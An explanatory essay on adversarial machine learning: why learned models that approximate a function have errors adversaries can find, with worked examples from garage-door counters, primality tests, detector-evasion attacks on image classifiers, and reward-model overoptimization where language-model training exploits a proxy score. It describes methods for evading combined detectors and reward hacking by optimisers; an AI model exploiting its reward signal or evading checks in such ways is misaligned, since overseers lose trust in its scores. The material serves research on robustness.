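# Can machine learning be robust to adversaries when it only approximates the problem?

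## What does it mean for a learned model to approximate a problem, and what can an adversary do?

Machine learning builds a program from examples. An engineer who cannot write down the rule that separates spam from ordinary mail can collect a few hundred thousand messages, label each one, and let a training procedure adjust the parameters of a general-purpose formula until its answers match most of the labels. The trained model then usually gives the right answer on most new messages of the same sort. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes most machine learning in production as "applied function approximation". Adversarial machine learning is the study of what happens when someone looks for inputs where the approximation is wrong. One old worry in the field is that an adversary will always find such inputs, which would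 make machine learning a poor tool wherever there is an opponent.

### A garage door

A problem's *target function* gives the correct answer for every possible input. Suppose each press of a garage door remote sends a signed message containing a 20-bit counter that goes up with every press, and the receiver stores the last counter it accepted. The door should open only if the new counter is strictly greater than the stored one. Otherwise, anyone who recorded an earlier signal could replay it to open the door. The input here is the pair of counters, and the answer is yes or no. There are about 1.1 trillion possible pairs, and one line of ordinary code computes the correct answer for all of them.

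Suppose somebody instead trains a model on random pairs with correct labels, and it learns to answer yes when the new counter is greater than *or equal to* the stored one. Its *error set* is the set of all inputs on which its answer differs from the target function, which here is the 1,048,576 pairs in which the two numbers are equal. Its *error rate* is the probability that an input drawn at random from a stated distribution falls in the error set. If every pair is equally likely, the error rate is about one in a million, and the model would get a perfect score on a test of ten thousand random pairs 99 times out of 100. But the thief with the recording gets in every time, because a replayed message carries the same counter that the receiver has just stored.

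The definition has to state a distribution because the error rate depends on it. With the same error set, this model has an error rate of one in a million on random pairs, zero on the owner's own button presses and 100% on replays.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, use this same pair of functions, "greater" and "greater or equal" on two binary numbers, to show that better training would not have helped. A learner can identify which function produced the labels only from an example on which the two differ, and a random sample hardly ever contains one. They prove that if the functions differ on a share p of inputs, then with fewer than 1/(2p) random examples any learner will fail to identify at least one of the two with probability at least 1/4. This threshold is 524,288 examples for 20-bit counters and about nine quintillion for 64-bit counters.

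### Exact programs and fitted models

Testing whether a number is prime shows the contrast on a harder problem. A program that tries every smaller divisor is right about every number it will ever receive, because it follows the definition of a prime. There is no such guarantee for a model fitted to labelled numbers. *Exploring Prime Number Classification* (2024), a preprint, reports a trained classifier that recognised 99% of primes but also labelled 22% of non-primes as prime. Since non-primes are far more common, only 24% of the numbers the classifier labelled as prime were prime. In *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024), a popular method that combines many decision trees missed about two thirds of the primes among 24-bit numbers.

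*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024) proves an error bound for a better, though idealised, learner. The learner sees n random numbers between 1 and N, each labelled "prime" or "not prime", and picks the neural network with the shortest description among all those that fit every label. It is idealised because ordinary training does not search for the shortest description. Its error rate on a fresh random number is at most of order (ln N)/n. This is a strong bound on the average error, but it rules out every error only if it falls below 1/N, which requires n to exceed roughly N ln N, more examples than there are numbers. The paper also constructs, for any N, a network that agrees with the primality program on every number up to N. An error-free network therefore exists, but a modest random sample cannot guarantee that the learner finds it.

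### Close on average, close everywhere

We can measure how close a model comes to its target function by its average error over a distribution of inputs or by its largest error on any input. Mathematicians call the second kind of closeness *uniform*. When the answers are yes or no, the uniform error is zero if the model is right on every input and one if it is wrong on even one.

The standard guarantee for a model trained on samples, known as PAC ("probably approximately correct"), covers only its expected loss, which is its average loss over the distribution the samples come from. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK* that a model could therefore reach 100% accuracy and still be wrong throughout the regions to which that distribution gives zero probability. György and colleagues note that the largest error on any single input equals the largest average error under any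 distribution, so an adversary who searches for the worst input is in effect choosing the distribution.

The gap is just as visible when the output is a number. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) fitted a network to a wavy function of one variable from 1,000 samples. The average error was 0.0028 and the worst error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large. They also found that, to guarantee a small worst error for every target function that a network of a given shape can compute, any method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input variables and the depth of the network. For 15 inputs, seven layers, coefficients of at most 2 and an accuracy of 1/1024, that number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe, even if the learner can choose each sample point based on the earlier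 ones. If only the average error must be small, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

That theorem covers a whole class of targets, and a narrower class can need far fewer examples. As Berner and colleagues note, m points exactly determine a polynomial of degree less than m. Choosing the examples well also reduces the number needed. For the garage door, a result from György and colleagues implies that 82 suitable pairs would be enough for one standard kind of linear classifier to recover the rule without error, compared with half a million random ones. But whoever picks the 82 pairs must already know the rule, so they could write the line of code that implements it instead.

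None of this is unique to learned models. Cryptographic software usually tests whether a number is prime with the Miller–Rabin test, which checks an arithmetic condition that every prime satisfies and repeats the check with fresh random values. A composite number passes one round with probability at most 1/4. For most composites the probability is much lower, so a few rounds are enough for randomly generated candidates. The widely used library OpenSSL chose its default number of rounds on that basis and documented a failure rate below 2⁻⁸⁰. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) constructed 2048-bit composites that the library accepted with probability 1/16, because the documented rate applied only to randomly generated numbers. Forty rounds with random values reduce the probability to at most 2⁻⁸⁰ for any composite, since the bound of 1/4 holds for all of them. Fitted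 models seldom have a bound that holds for every input.

### What the adversary may do

An *adversary* is a person or process that chooses inputs to make the model fail, and an *adversarial example* is an input that the adversary has chosen or altered so that the model gets it wrong. The first systematic work concerned email. Spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled spam filtering as a formal game between filter and spammer. It assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. A year later, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) showed how a spammer without that knowledge could learn enough about a filter to get past it. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning suits adversarial settings at all. Around the same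 time, spammers moved their text into pictures, then added noise to the pictures once filters began to read them. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) evaded detectors of malicious PDF files by following the slope of the model's score. Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for the eye to see could make a deep network mislabel a photograph, and that the altered photograph often fooled other networks with a different design or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that many readers took this for a flaw of deep networks, although linear classifiers share it. Many later papers date the subject from the image work, which is about ten years too late according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017).

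What an attack can achieve depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what the adversary knows, which inputs it may submit and how much effort it can put in. These inputs fall into roughly three grades.

The least constrained adversary can submit any input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. Because nobody is watching, the thief can hold up a photograph, a mask or an abstract pattern.

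A more restricted adversary receives an ordinary input and may change it only within some limit. Most research on images caps how far the pixel values may move. This makes attacks easy to compare, but few real attackers face such a cap. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a deployed system whose attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over. Looser limits are common in practice. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop it or film it off a screen to get past copyright-matching software, and their viewers accept the result as long as they can follow the fight.

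Other adversaries may build the input from scratch, provided it still does its job. Malware must run, and spam must advertise something. For software, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) divides this condition into several parts, including which transformations are available, whether the program still behaves as before, and whether the result looks plausible. Such conditions sometimes protect the defender. When two computers use the Diffie–Hellman method to agree on a secret key, OpenSSL requires both the prime p and (p − 1)/2 to pass its primality test, and Albrecht and colleagues could not construct malicious values that met both requirements. Their attack did work against the libraries Bouncy Castle and Botan, which accepted looser choices. The garage thief is also constrained, because he cannot forge a signature and can only replay messages the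 remote has sent. This does not help the owner, because replays are what the model gets wrong.

An attacker who knows how a model works can find its errors in far fewer tries. Someone feeding random pairs to a copy of the garage receiver would need about a million tries, on average, to hit the first error, while someone who has read the model's rule needs only one. Researchers call full access to a model's internals *white-box* and access only to its answers *black-box*, with many settings in between. Secrecy protects a model less than it seems to. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, imagine an image classifier that stops reporting its probabilities and returns only the likeliest label. The attacker can no longer use the slope of those probabilities to choose how to change an image, but the classifier still gets the same images wrong. The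 attacker can train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the original, which very often works.

The number of attempts also matters. A chosen composite that passes with probability 1/16 will probably fail the first time, but an attacker with fifty independent tries has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Albrecht and colleagues warn about applications that silently reject a bad value and wait for the next one. The threat model should also specify who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of it and train on them, but a defender who first publishes a fixed model must withstand any attack devised later.

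### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the claim that an adversary can always exploit a learned model comes apart into four premises:

1. The error set is not empty.
2. Part of the error set lies within the adversary's reach, meaning among the inputs it may submit.
3. The adversary can find that part at a cost it can afford.
4. The resulting failure does harm that nothing else contains.

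The conclusion needs all of them, for every model and every opponent, and each can fail while the others hold.

The first claim is false for the line of code in the garage receiver and for the error-free network that Chatterjee and Sudijono construct. It is very hard to deny for a model that recognises faces or spam, because nobody can write down the target function to check the model against on every input.

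What an adversary can do depends on the grade of adversary. If the garage attacker gets a random pair of counters and can flip at most two bits, he can produce a tie in only about one case in 5,000. The distance from an ordinary input to the nearest error is different from the error rate. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks computed against its current version, is meant to increase that distance.

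Cryptography depends on the third premise being false. The key to a cipher exists and anyone may try it, but finding it takes too much computation. The Baillie–PSW primality test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round with a different kind of check, is a closer parallel. According to Albrecht and colleagues, no composite is known to pass it, though nobody has proved that none can. Goodfellow and Papernot left open whether defenders of learned models could ever reach a comparable position. An attacker who knows exactly what to do may also decide it isn't worthwhile. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer leaves a message alone when disguising it would cost more than getting it through is worth, for instance because the disguised version would no longer sell anything.

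As for the fourth premise, a self-driving car has to cope with stop signs blown down by the wind, so its designers must already plan for a sign detector that misses one. Gilmer and colleagues observe that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors assuming that a determined attacker can beat them, and use them to catch known malware families from unsophisticated authors or to route suspicious files to the right human analyst.

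## How do errors found by an adversary differ from accidental errors?

Most of what engineers know about reliability concerns keeping a system working despite accidents, such as worn-out parts, corrupted memory or a mistyped variable name. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, contrasts this with the problem of an intelligent opponent. It deals with cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which, for instance, a cash machine and a bank verify each other's identity. An opponent who controls the network can alter, redirect or replay any message, so a protocol is hard to get right even though it typically has only two to five messages. The designer is in effect programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Anderson and Needham call this Satan's computer, and they call the ordinary unreliable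 kind Murphy's computer, after the saying that anything that can go wrong will.

Flaws in such protocols can go unnoticed through years of normal use, because honest users never send the messages that trigger them. A protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1982 allowed the recipient of a message to impersonate its sender, and nobody noticed for twelve years. A protocol that Needham co-designed in 1978 had a flaw that stayed hidden for seventeen years.

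### Expected loss and maximum loss

The contrast resembles the one between a model's average error and its largest error, with harm in place of error. Let L(x) be the harm that results when a system receives input x, which is zero if the system handles x correctly. Let P(x) be the probability of receiving x in ordinary use. Then:

- expected loss per use = Σ P(x) · L(x), summed over all inputs
- maximum loss per use = max L(x), over the inputs that the adversary may submit

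The maximum loss does not weight inputs by their probability, P(x). Making a failing input rarer reduces the expected loss, but the maximum stays the same as long as the adversary can still reach the worst failing input.

Suppose a bank uses a model to check a million payments a day, and the model errs on one random payment in ten million, or about once every ten days. Suppose also that one payment in a thousand is for $10,000, the rest are for $10, and each error costs the bank the full amount of the payment. The average payment is about $20, so accidental errors cost the bank about $2 a day. An adversary who can compute failing inputs can make the model fail on every attempt, and would naturally choose $10,000 payments. A hundred attempts would cost the bank $1 million.

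An adversary who can only guess needs about ten million tries on average, which would take 27 years at a thousand tries a day. Limiting tries is therefore a good defence against guessing, but it hardly hinders someone who can compute an error and needs only one try. Once a guess succeeds, the guesser can also stop guessing, because the same input will work again. If the bank halves the model's error rate, it halves its accidental losses and doubles the guesser's work, but someone who can compute one of the remaining errors is no worse off.

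Maximum loss is also a flawed measure when the adversary can submit any input and use unlimited resources, because it is then very high for almost every system and doesn't distinguish a good design from a bad one. It becomes informative only with a threat model and, in practice, an estimate of the resources an attack requires.

### Why redundancy does not carry over

The standard way to build a reliable system from unreliable parts is to use several of them. If three components each fail on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, then all three fail together on one input in a billion. (If the system takes a majority vote, two failures are enough, which happens on about three inputs in a million.) One in a billion is the probability that a random input falls where the three error sets overlap. An adversary doesn't choose inputs at random and needs only one from the overlap. One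 in a billion of the garage receiver's 1.1 trillion possible inputs would still be about 1,100 inputs.

A calculation that assumes components fail independently is often wrong even without an adversary, because components built by different people tend to fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program separately. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They ran every version on a million random tests in 1984. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight versions failed at once.

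The shared mistakes came from parts of the problem that are hard for anybody. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. More than one forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. The programmers were students and the program was small, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

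An adversary makes matters worse by searching for inputs that every part of a system gets wrong. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three detectors of manipulated images, designed separately by other researchers, and rejected any image that at least one of them flagged. The attack adjusted an image until the highest of the three suspicion scores was below the alarm threshold and the classifier was also wrong. Without any detector, the attack had to change an image by 0.11 on average, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values, which were scaled from 0 to 1. With all three detectors, it had to change the image by 0.18, a difference people still could not see.

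Three detectors helped so little partly because an image that evades one often evades another. When He and colleagues attacked only the detector of Gong and colleagues, 96% of the resulting images also evaded the one by Feinman and colleagues, and 43% evaded the one by Metzen and colleagues. But only 21% and 18% of the images made to evade Feinman's detector evaded the other two. An attacker without access to all three detectors would therefore have had a harder time, but the experiment assumed an attacker who knew everything about the defence.

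He and colleagues also attacked a defence whose parts were meant to complement each other. It compares the classifier's answers on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. In its designers' tests, the detector was right 99.74% of the time on a mixture of normal images and images from attacks not designed to evade it, but an attack designed to evade it succeeded on every image. For colour photographs, getting past the whole detector took a smaller change (0.60) than fooling a classifier that only reduced the colours (0.95).

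Redundancy would still work against an adversary if no input within the adversary's reach made all the components fail. To show that no such input exists, a designer has to examine which errors the components share, because multiplying their failure rates can't establish this.

### Repetition and timing

A successful attack takes little effort to repeat, whereas an accident doesn't make the next one more likely. Anderson and Needham describe a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks, which wanted its cash machines to work at night while the central computer was busy. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but didn't link it to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine found that he could write someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw their money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others. At least two criminal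 trials followed, and the bank had to move to fully online processing.

Schneier (2001), in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes an opponent as someone who makes things fail at the worst time, and then "again and again". Software is especially exposed to repeated failure because every copy is the same. Bridges built to one design rust at different rates, but an input that fools one copy of a model fools all of them until somebody changes the model.

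An attacker can also save a flaw until it is worth using. One protocol that Anderson and Needham discuss gives two users a temporary key with a time stamp, so that the key soon expires. But the server that passes the key along replaces the old time stamp with a new one, so an eavesdropper can keep the key valid for weeks by repeatedly sending the encrypted message back to the server. He cannot read the key himself, but if he steals one of the users' smartcards in that time, he can use it to decrypt the key and read a conversation that they thought could no longer be recovered. In the bank example above, timing accounts for a factor of 500, since the attacker's payment is for $10,000 and the average one is for $20.

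### Where the errors are

Repetition and timing would matter even if adversaries found the same errors that occur by accident, but in image recognition the errors are mostly different. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied this with the artificial task of deciding whether a curve in a small picture crosses itself. A computer drew each curve from a list of parameters, so they could generate as many pictures as they liked and calculate the correct answer for each. They measured how hard a picture was by finding how far they had to move the parameters before the correct answer changed. A curve that only just crosses itself is close to this true boundary, while one with a big loop is far from it.

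They trained a standard image classifier on 66 million pictures, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. It correctly classified 98.75% of new pictures. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases. Of the pictures it got wrong, 53% were within the smallest distance from the true boundary that the experiment measured, compared with 6% of all pictures. People would struggle with many of these pictures too.

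Then they attacked the classifier with pixel changes that were very hard to see. Accuracy fell to 12.86%. These errors were not concentrated near the boundary. The attack worked on almost any picture, including ones with a large and obvious loop.

Another attack changed the parameters of the curve instead of the pixels, so every result was a picture the computer could have drawn. It recalculated the correct answer after each change, in case the change had altered it. The most effective version still left accuracy at 94.8%. Larger changes did less damage because they often turned a hard curve into an easy one. Restricting the search to realistic inputs removed over 90% of the adversarial errors, and the remaining errors were closer to the true boundary than typical pictures were.

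Kindermans and Staats got a similar result by adding random noise to the pictures during training, which made slightly altered pixels part of normal input. Accuracy under the pixel attack was then 92.84%. Even so, a computed change did much more damage than random noise of the same size.

This is good evidence that a classifier can be nearly perfect on the inputs it will normally receive and wrong on inputs very close to them. It also suggests that more and better data helps a great deal against an adversary who has to stay within normal inputs, but real attackers are seldom so restricted. The remedy is also hard to transfer to photographs. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the height and width of their pictures, a comparable attack on the noise-trained model reduced its accuracy to 88.52%. Nobody has a list of parameters that generates all realistic photographs, and other researchers have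 defeated defences that tried to learn one. Training with noise has also helped less on photographs. Realistic inputs are not always safe either, since an experiment with concentric spheres found adversarial errors among points on the spheres themselves.

### Errors without an opponent

Some errors are not random, even though nobody is trying to cause them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, argued in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016) that designers should assume the worst about a learner's mistakes even when it has no opponent. Theory can often guarantee that a learner will make only a limited number of mistakes in total, as long as it keeps receiving feedback, but it guarantees almost nothing about when they will happen. Christiano saw three ways to respond. Designers could give up supervised learning, which works too well to abandon,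 or understand it well enough to control its errors, which may not be possible. He preferred to build systems that still work if a small number of errors come at the worst possible points.

His example is a learner that must say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. The trainer checks the answer by asking the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the learner if the three answers are consistent. The trainer then picks one half at random, splits it again, and repeats this until one number is left, which a person can check. If the learner would never fail any of these checks, all its answers must be right. But suppose its only mistake is to treat 1 as prime. Its answer for every range that includes 1 will then be wrong, including the answer for 1 to 8,000, yet all its answers will be consistent with each other. The check reaches the number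 1 only once in 8,000 runs on average, so the learner will give the wrong answer for the full range about 8,000 times before a check exposes the error.

No one in this story is hostile. Christiano thinks the failure shows that the training procedure rarely directs feedback to the point that decides the outcome, which is a flaw with or without an adversary. A proof that a system tolerates adversarial errors would rule out this flaw and others nobody has thought of. He accepts that some methods may work in practice without passing this test, but he would then want to know which assumption rules out the failure.

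Feedback also determines how often an error repeats. If a learner gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, each theoretical "mistake" means about a hundred bad decisions. If it gets no feedback because its developers have released a version that no longer updates, it can repeat the same error without limit.

A bound on the number of errors is not enough when a single error is unacceptable. In *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), Christiano treats such cases separately, judging a learner by both the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe and the reward it earns if it doesn't, so that good average performance cannot make up for a disaster. In principle, developers could prevent catastrophes by running the learner in every possible environment before deployment, adding any catastrophe to its training data with a penalty, and starting again. For a competent learner, this ends after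 a limited number of rounds. But the number of environments to search is exponentially large, and the procedure assumes that some way of acting avoids catastrophe whatever happens. As a practical substitute for the full search, he suggests training a second system to find failures, which is a form of adversarial training.

### When an optimiser exploits a learned score

The most common case of this kind today involves a *reward model*. Developers show people pairs of answers from a language model, ask which is better, and train the reward model to predict their choices. Then they adjust the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so it has errors, and the adjustment favours any answer whose score is too high. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points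 out that the adversary here may be "a relatively stupid optimization process", such as stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to improve a score. The article considers training by imitation less risky, because matching human examples offers less to exploit.

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It works much like the guessing adversary. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every answer without the flaw. A user who gets a single random answer will see the flaw 0.01% of the time, but a user who gets the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers will see it 63% of the time.

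Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a language model against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

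One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the gold score was back up to 0.55, with an answer about potholes. Results for single questions are erratic, so the pattern is clear only in averages over many questions.

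To describe the averages, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and defined d as its square root. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which makes d about 2.4 for n = 1,000 and 3.2 for n = 60,000. The average gold score R, counted from zero before optimisation, followed these formulas:

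- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α measures how much real improvement each step brings at the start, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the gain is zero, and beyond it the answers are worse than with no optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the scores well.

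Random noise in the proxy score would slow the rise in the gold score but not make it fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus random noise, choosing the highest scores would select partly for quality and partly for noise. If both varied by the same amount and followed a normal distribution, half of every apparent gain would be real. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the actual decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. Kindermans and Staats found something similar with pictures of curves, where the search also succeeded by leaving the region that the training data covered.

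Bigger proxies and more data both helped. As the proxies grew, β shrank smoothly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more, and versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Collecting new judgements during training should work better. If developers retrain the proxy in k rounds over the same total distance, the reinforcement learning formula implies a gain of βd ln k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round.

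These formulas describe an optimiser with no strategy. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they expected that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large pool of possible answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each question makes a random share p of them relevant. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and they provide no information about the rest. The most that any method can do is to pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. There is a separate limit if the KL divergence may not exceed K. Together these give:

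- average gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

A well-chosen set of comparisons provably comes within a constant factor of this limit. So the amount of optimisation a reward model can support grows only logarithmically with the amount of data used to train it. If K is too small, the developer wastes some of the data, and if it is too large, the optimiser starts to exploit the proxy's errors.

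Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, although the larger proxies favoured the square root more clearly. Either way, additional data has rapidly diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises the peak by about 41%.

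## Does a small error rate imply an error within an adversary's reach?

An adversary who can alter an ordinary input only slightly needs an error close to that input. The garage receiver has an error rate of one in a million, yet a random pair of counters is on average ten bit flips away from a tie, which is a quarter of the pair's bits. In 2018 several research groups proved that in many high-dimensional spaces, if a model is wrong on even a small share of inputs, almost every input lies close to one of its errors. The second premise of the argument would then follow from the first. The proofs are sound, but they assume that the inputs are spread out in particular ways, and measurements suggest that photographs are spread out quite differently.

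### Telling two spheres apart

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. The points lie in random directions from the origin, half at distance 1 and half at distance 1.3, so they are on two concentric spheres. The model has to decide which sphere a point is on. One line of code could do this without error by comparing the point's distance from the origin with 1.15.

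The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, where it made no errors. They then searched for errors by starting at a random point, taking a small step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, and rescaling the result to the starting point's length. They repeated this up to 1,000 times, stopping at the first error. The rescaling ensured that every point was a legitimate input with the same correct answer as the starting point.

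Points on the inner sphere were on average 0.18 from an error. Random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 of them was 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore about seven times closer to an error than to any other point in a large random sample.

The researchers also ran the search for all 1,000 steps to find the worst errors it could, then examined a flat slice through the space that contained two of these worst directions. The outer sphere meets this slice in a circle, and the network misclassified the entire circle, so the errors were not isolated points. In a slice along two random directions, the network's decision boundary was almost exactly midway between the spheres.

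Whether the search found errors, and how close they were, depended on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the same network learned the task without error from 100 examples. With 10 to 90 dimensions, the search found no errors, although that doesn't prove there were none. With 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7, and with 500 at 0.18.

Many researchers at the time believed that adversarial examples lie outside the region where real data occur, and some built defences on that idea. Here the errors lay exactly on the spheres, where the data were, unlike most of the errors Kindermans and Staats found in their pictures of curves.

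### Why rare errors can be close to everything

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the errors of any model can be from typical points. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model gets wrong. An *isoperimetric inequality*, a classical result in geometry, shows that these errors are farthest from typical points when they form a cap, meaning all points whose first coordinate exceeds some height.

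On a globe, a cap with 1% of the surface extends only 11.5 degrees from the pole, and most of the globe is far from it. On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/500, and the first coordinate, which gives the point's distance from the equator, is typically about 0.045 in size. Almost the whole sphere is therefore close to the equator, and a cap has to extend nearly to the equator to contain 1% of the surface.

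The calculation takes three steps:

1. In n dimensions, the first coordinate of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.
2. A cap therefore contains a share μ of the sphere if its edge is at height Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.
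3. The average point is at height 0, and near the equator the distance to the cap is about the difference in height. Since no other shape does better, for any model:

- mean distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10, which puts the edge of the cap six degrees from the equator. Greater accuracy moves the errors away, but very slowly. To double the distance, the model would need an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, roughly 6,000 times lower. To triple it, the model would need about 1.5 in a trillion.

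The two-layer network made no errors in random tests, so we can't calculate how close it came to this limit. If its true error rate was one in ten million, the limit would be 0.23, compared with the measured distance of 0.18. Gilmer and colleagues made a better comparison using 60 other training runs, which covered three network designs and training sets from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. They measured error rates and distances at several stages of training, while the networks still made enough errors to count. All the networks stayed close to the theoretical limit, including one with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. Their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed, so in this task the errors were close because the networks made any errors at all, not because those errors were in especially bad places.

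Conversely, if a model is reasonably accurate on the spheres, a small change will turn a typical error into a correctly classified point. Nearly every error is therefore "adversarial" relative to some correctly classified point. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that in this task no detector could find a feature that distinguishes tampered inputs from other errors.

### Errors in noisy photographs

Nobody knows the distribution of photographs well enough to repeat this proof for them. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* by adding random noise from a known distribution to a single photograph.

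Suppose each number in an image receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the model then errs with probability μ. Suppose also that the model is linear, so that its errors fill all the space beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the clean image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, and the noisy copy is an error whenever it exceeds d. Therefore:

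- d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The formula for this distance does not include the number of dimensions, n, but the typical size of the noise, σ√n, grows with it. For an input of three numbers, the noise typically moves the input by about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, have 3,072 numbers each, and the same noise moves them by about 5.54. A 1% error rate under this noise therefore implies an error about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

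Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some were trained normally, others were trained on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 model was trained adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. Most of the distances were close to the formula's predictions. The adversarially trained model differed most from the predictions, with errors further away than expected.

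The formula matches search results less closely for individual pictures. For one ImageNet photograph, noise of typical size 31.4 made the classifier label it "miniature poodle" once in 1,000 tries. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

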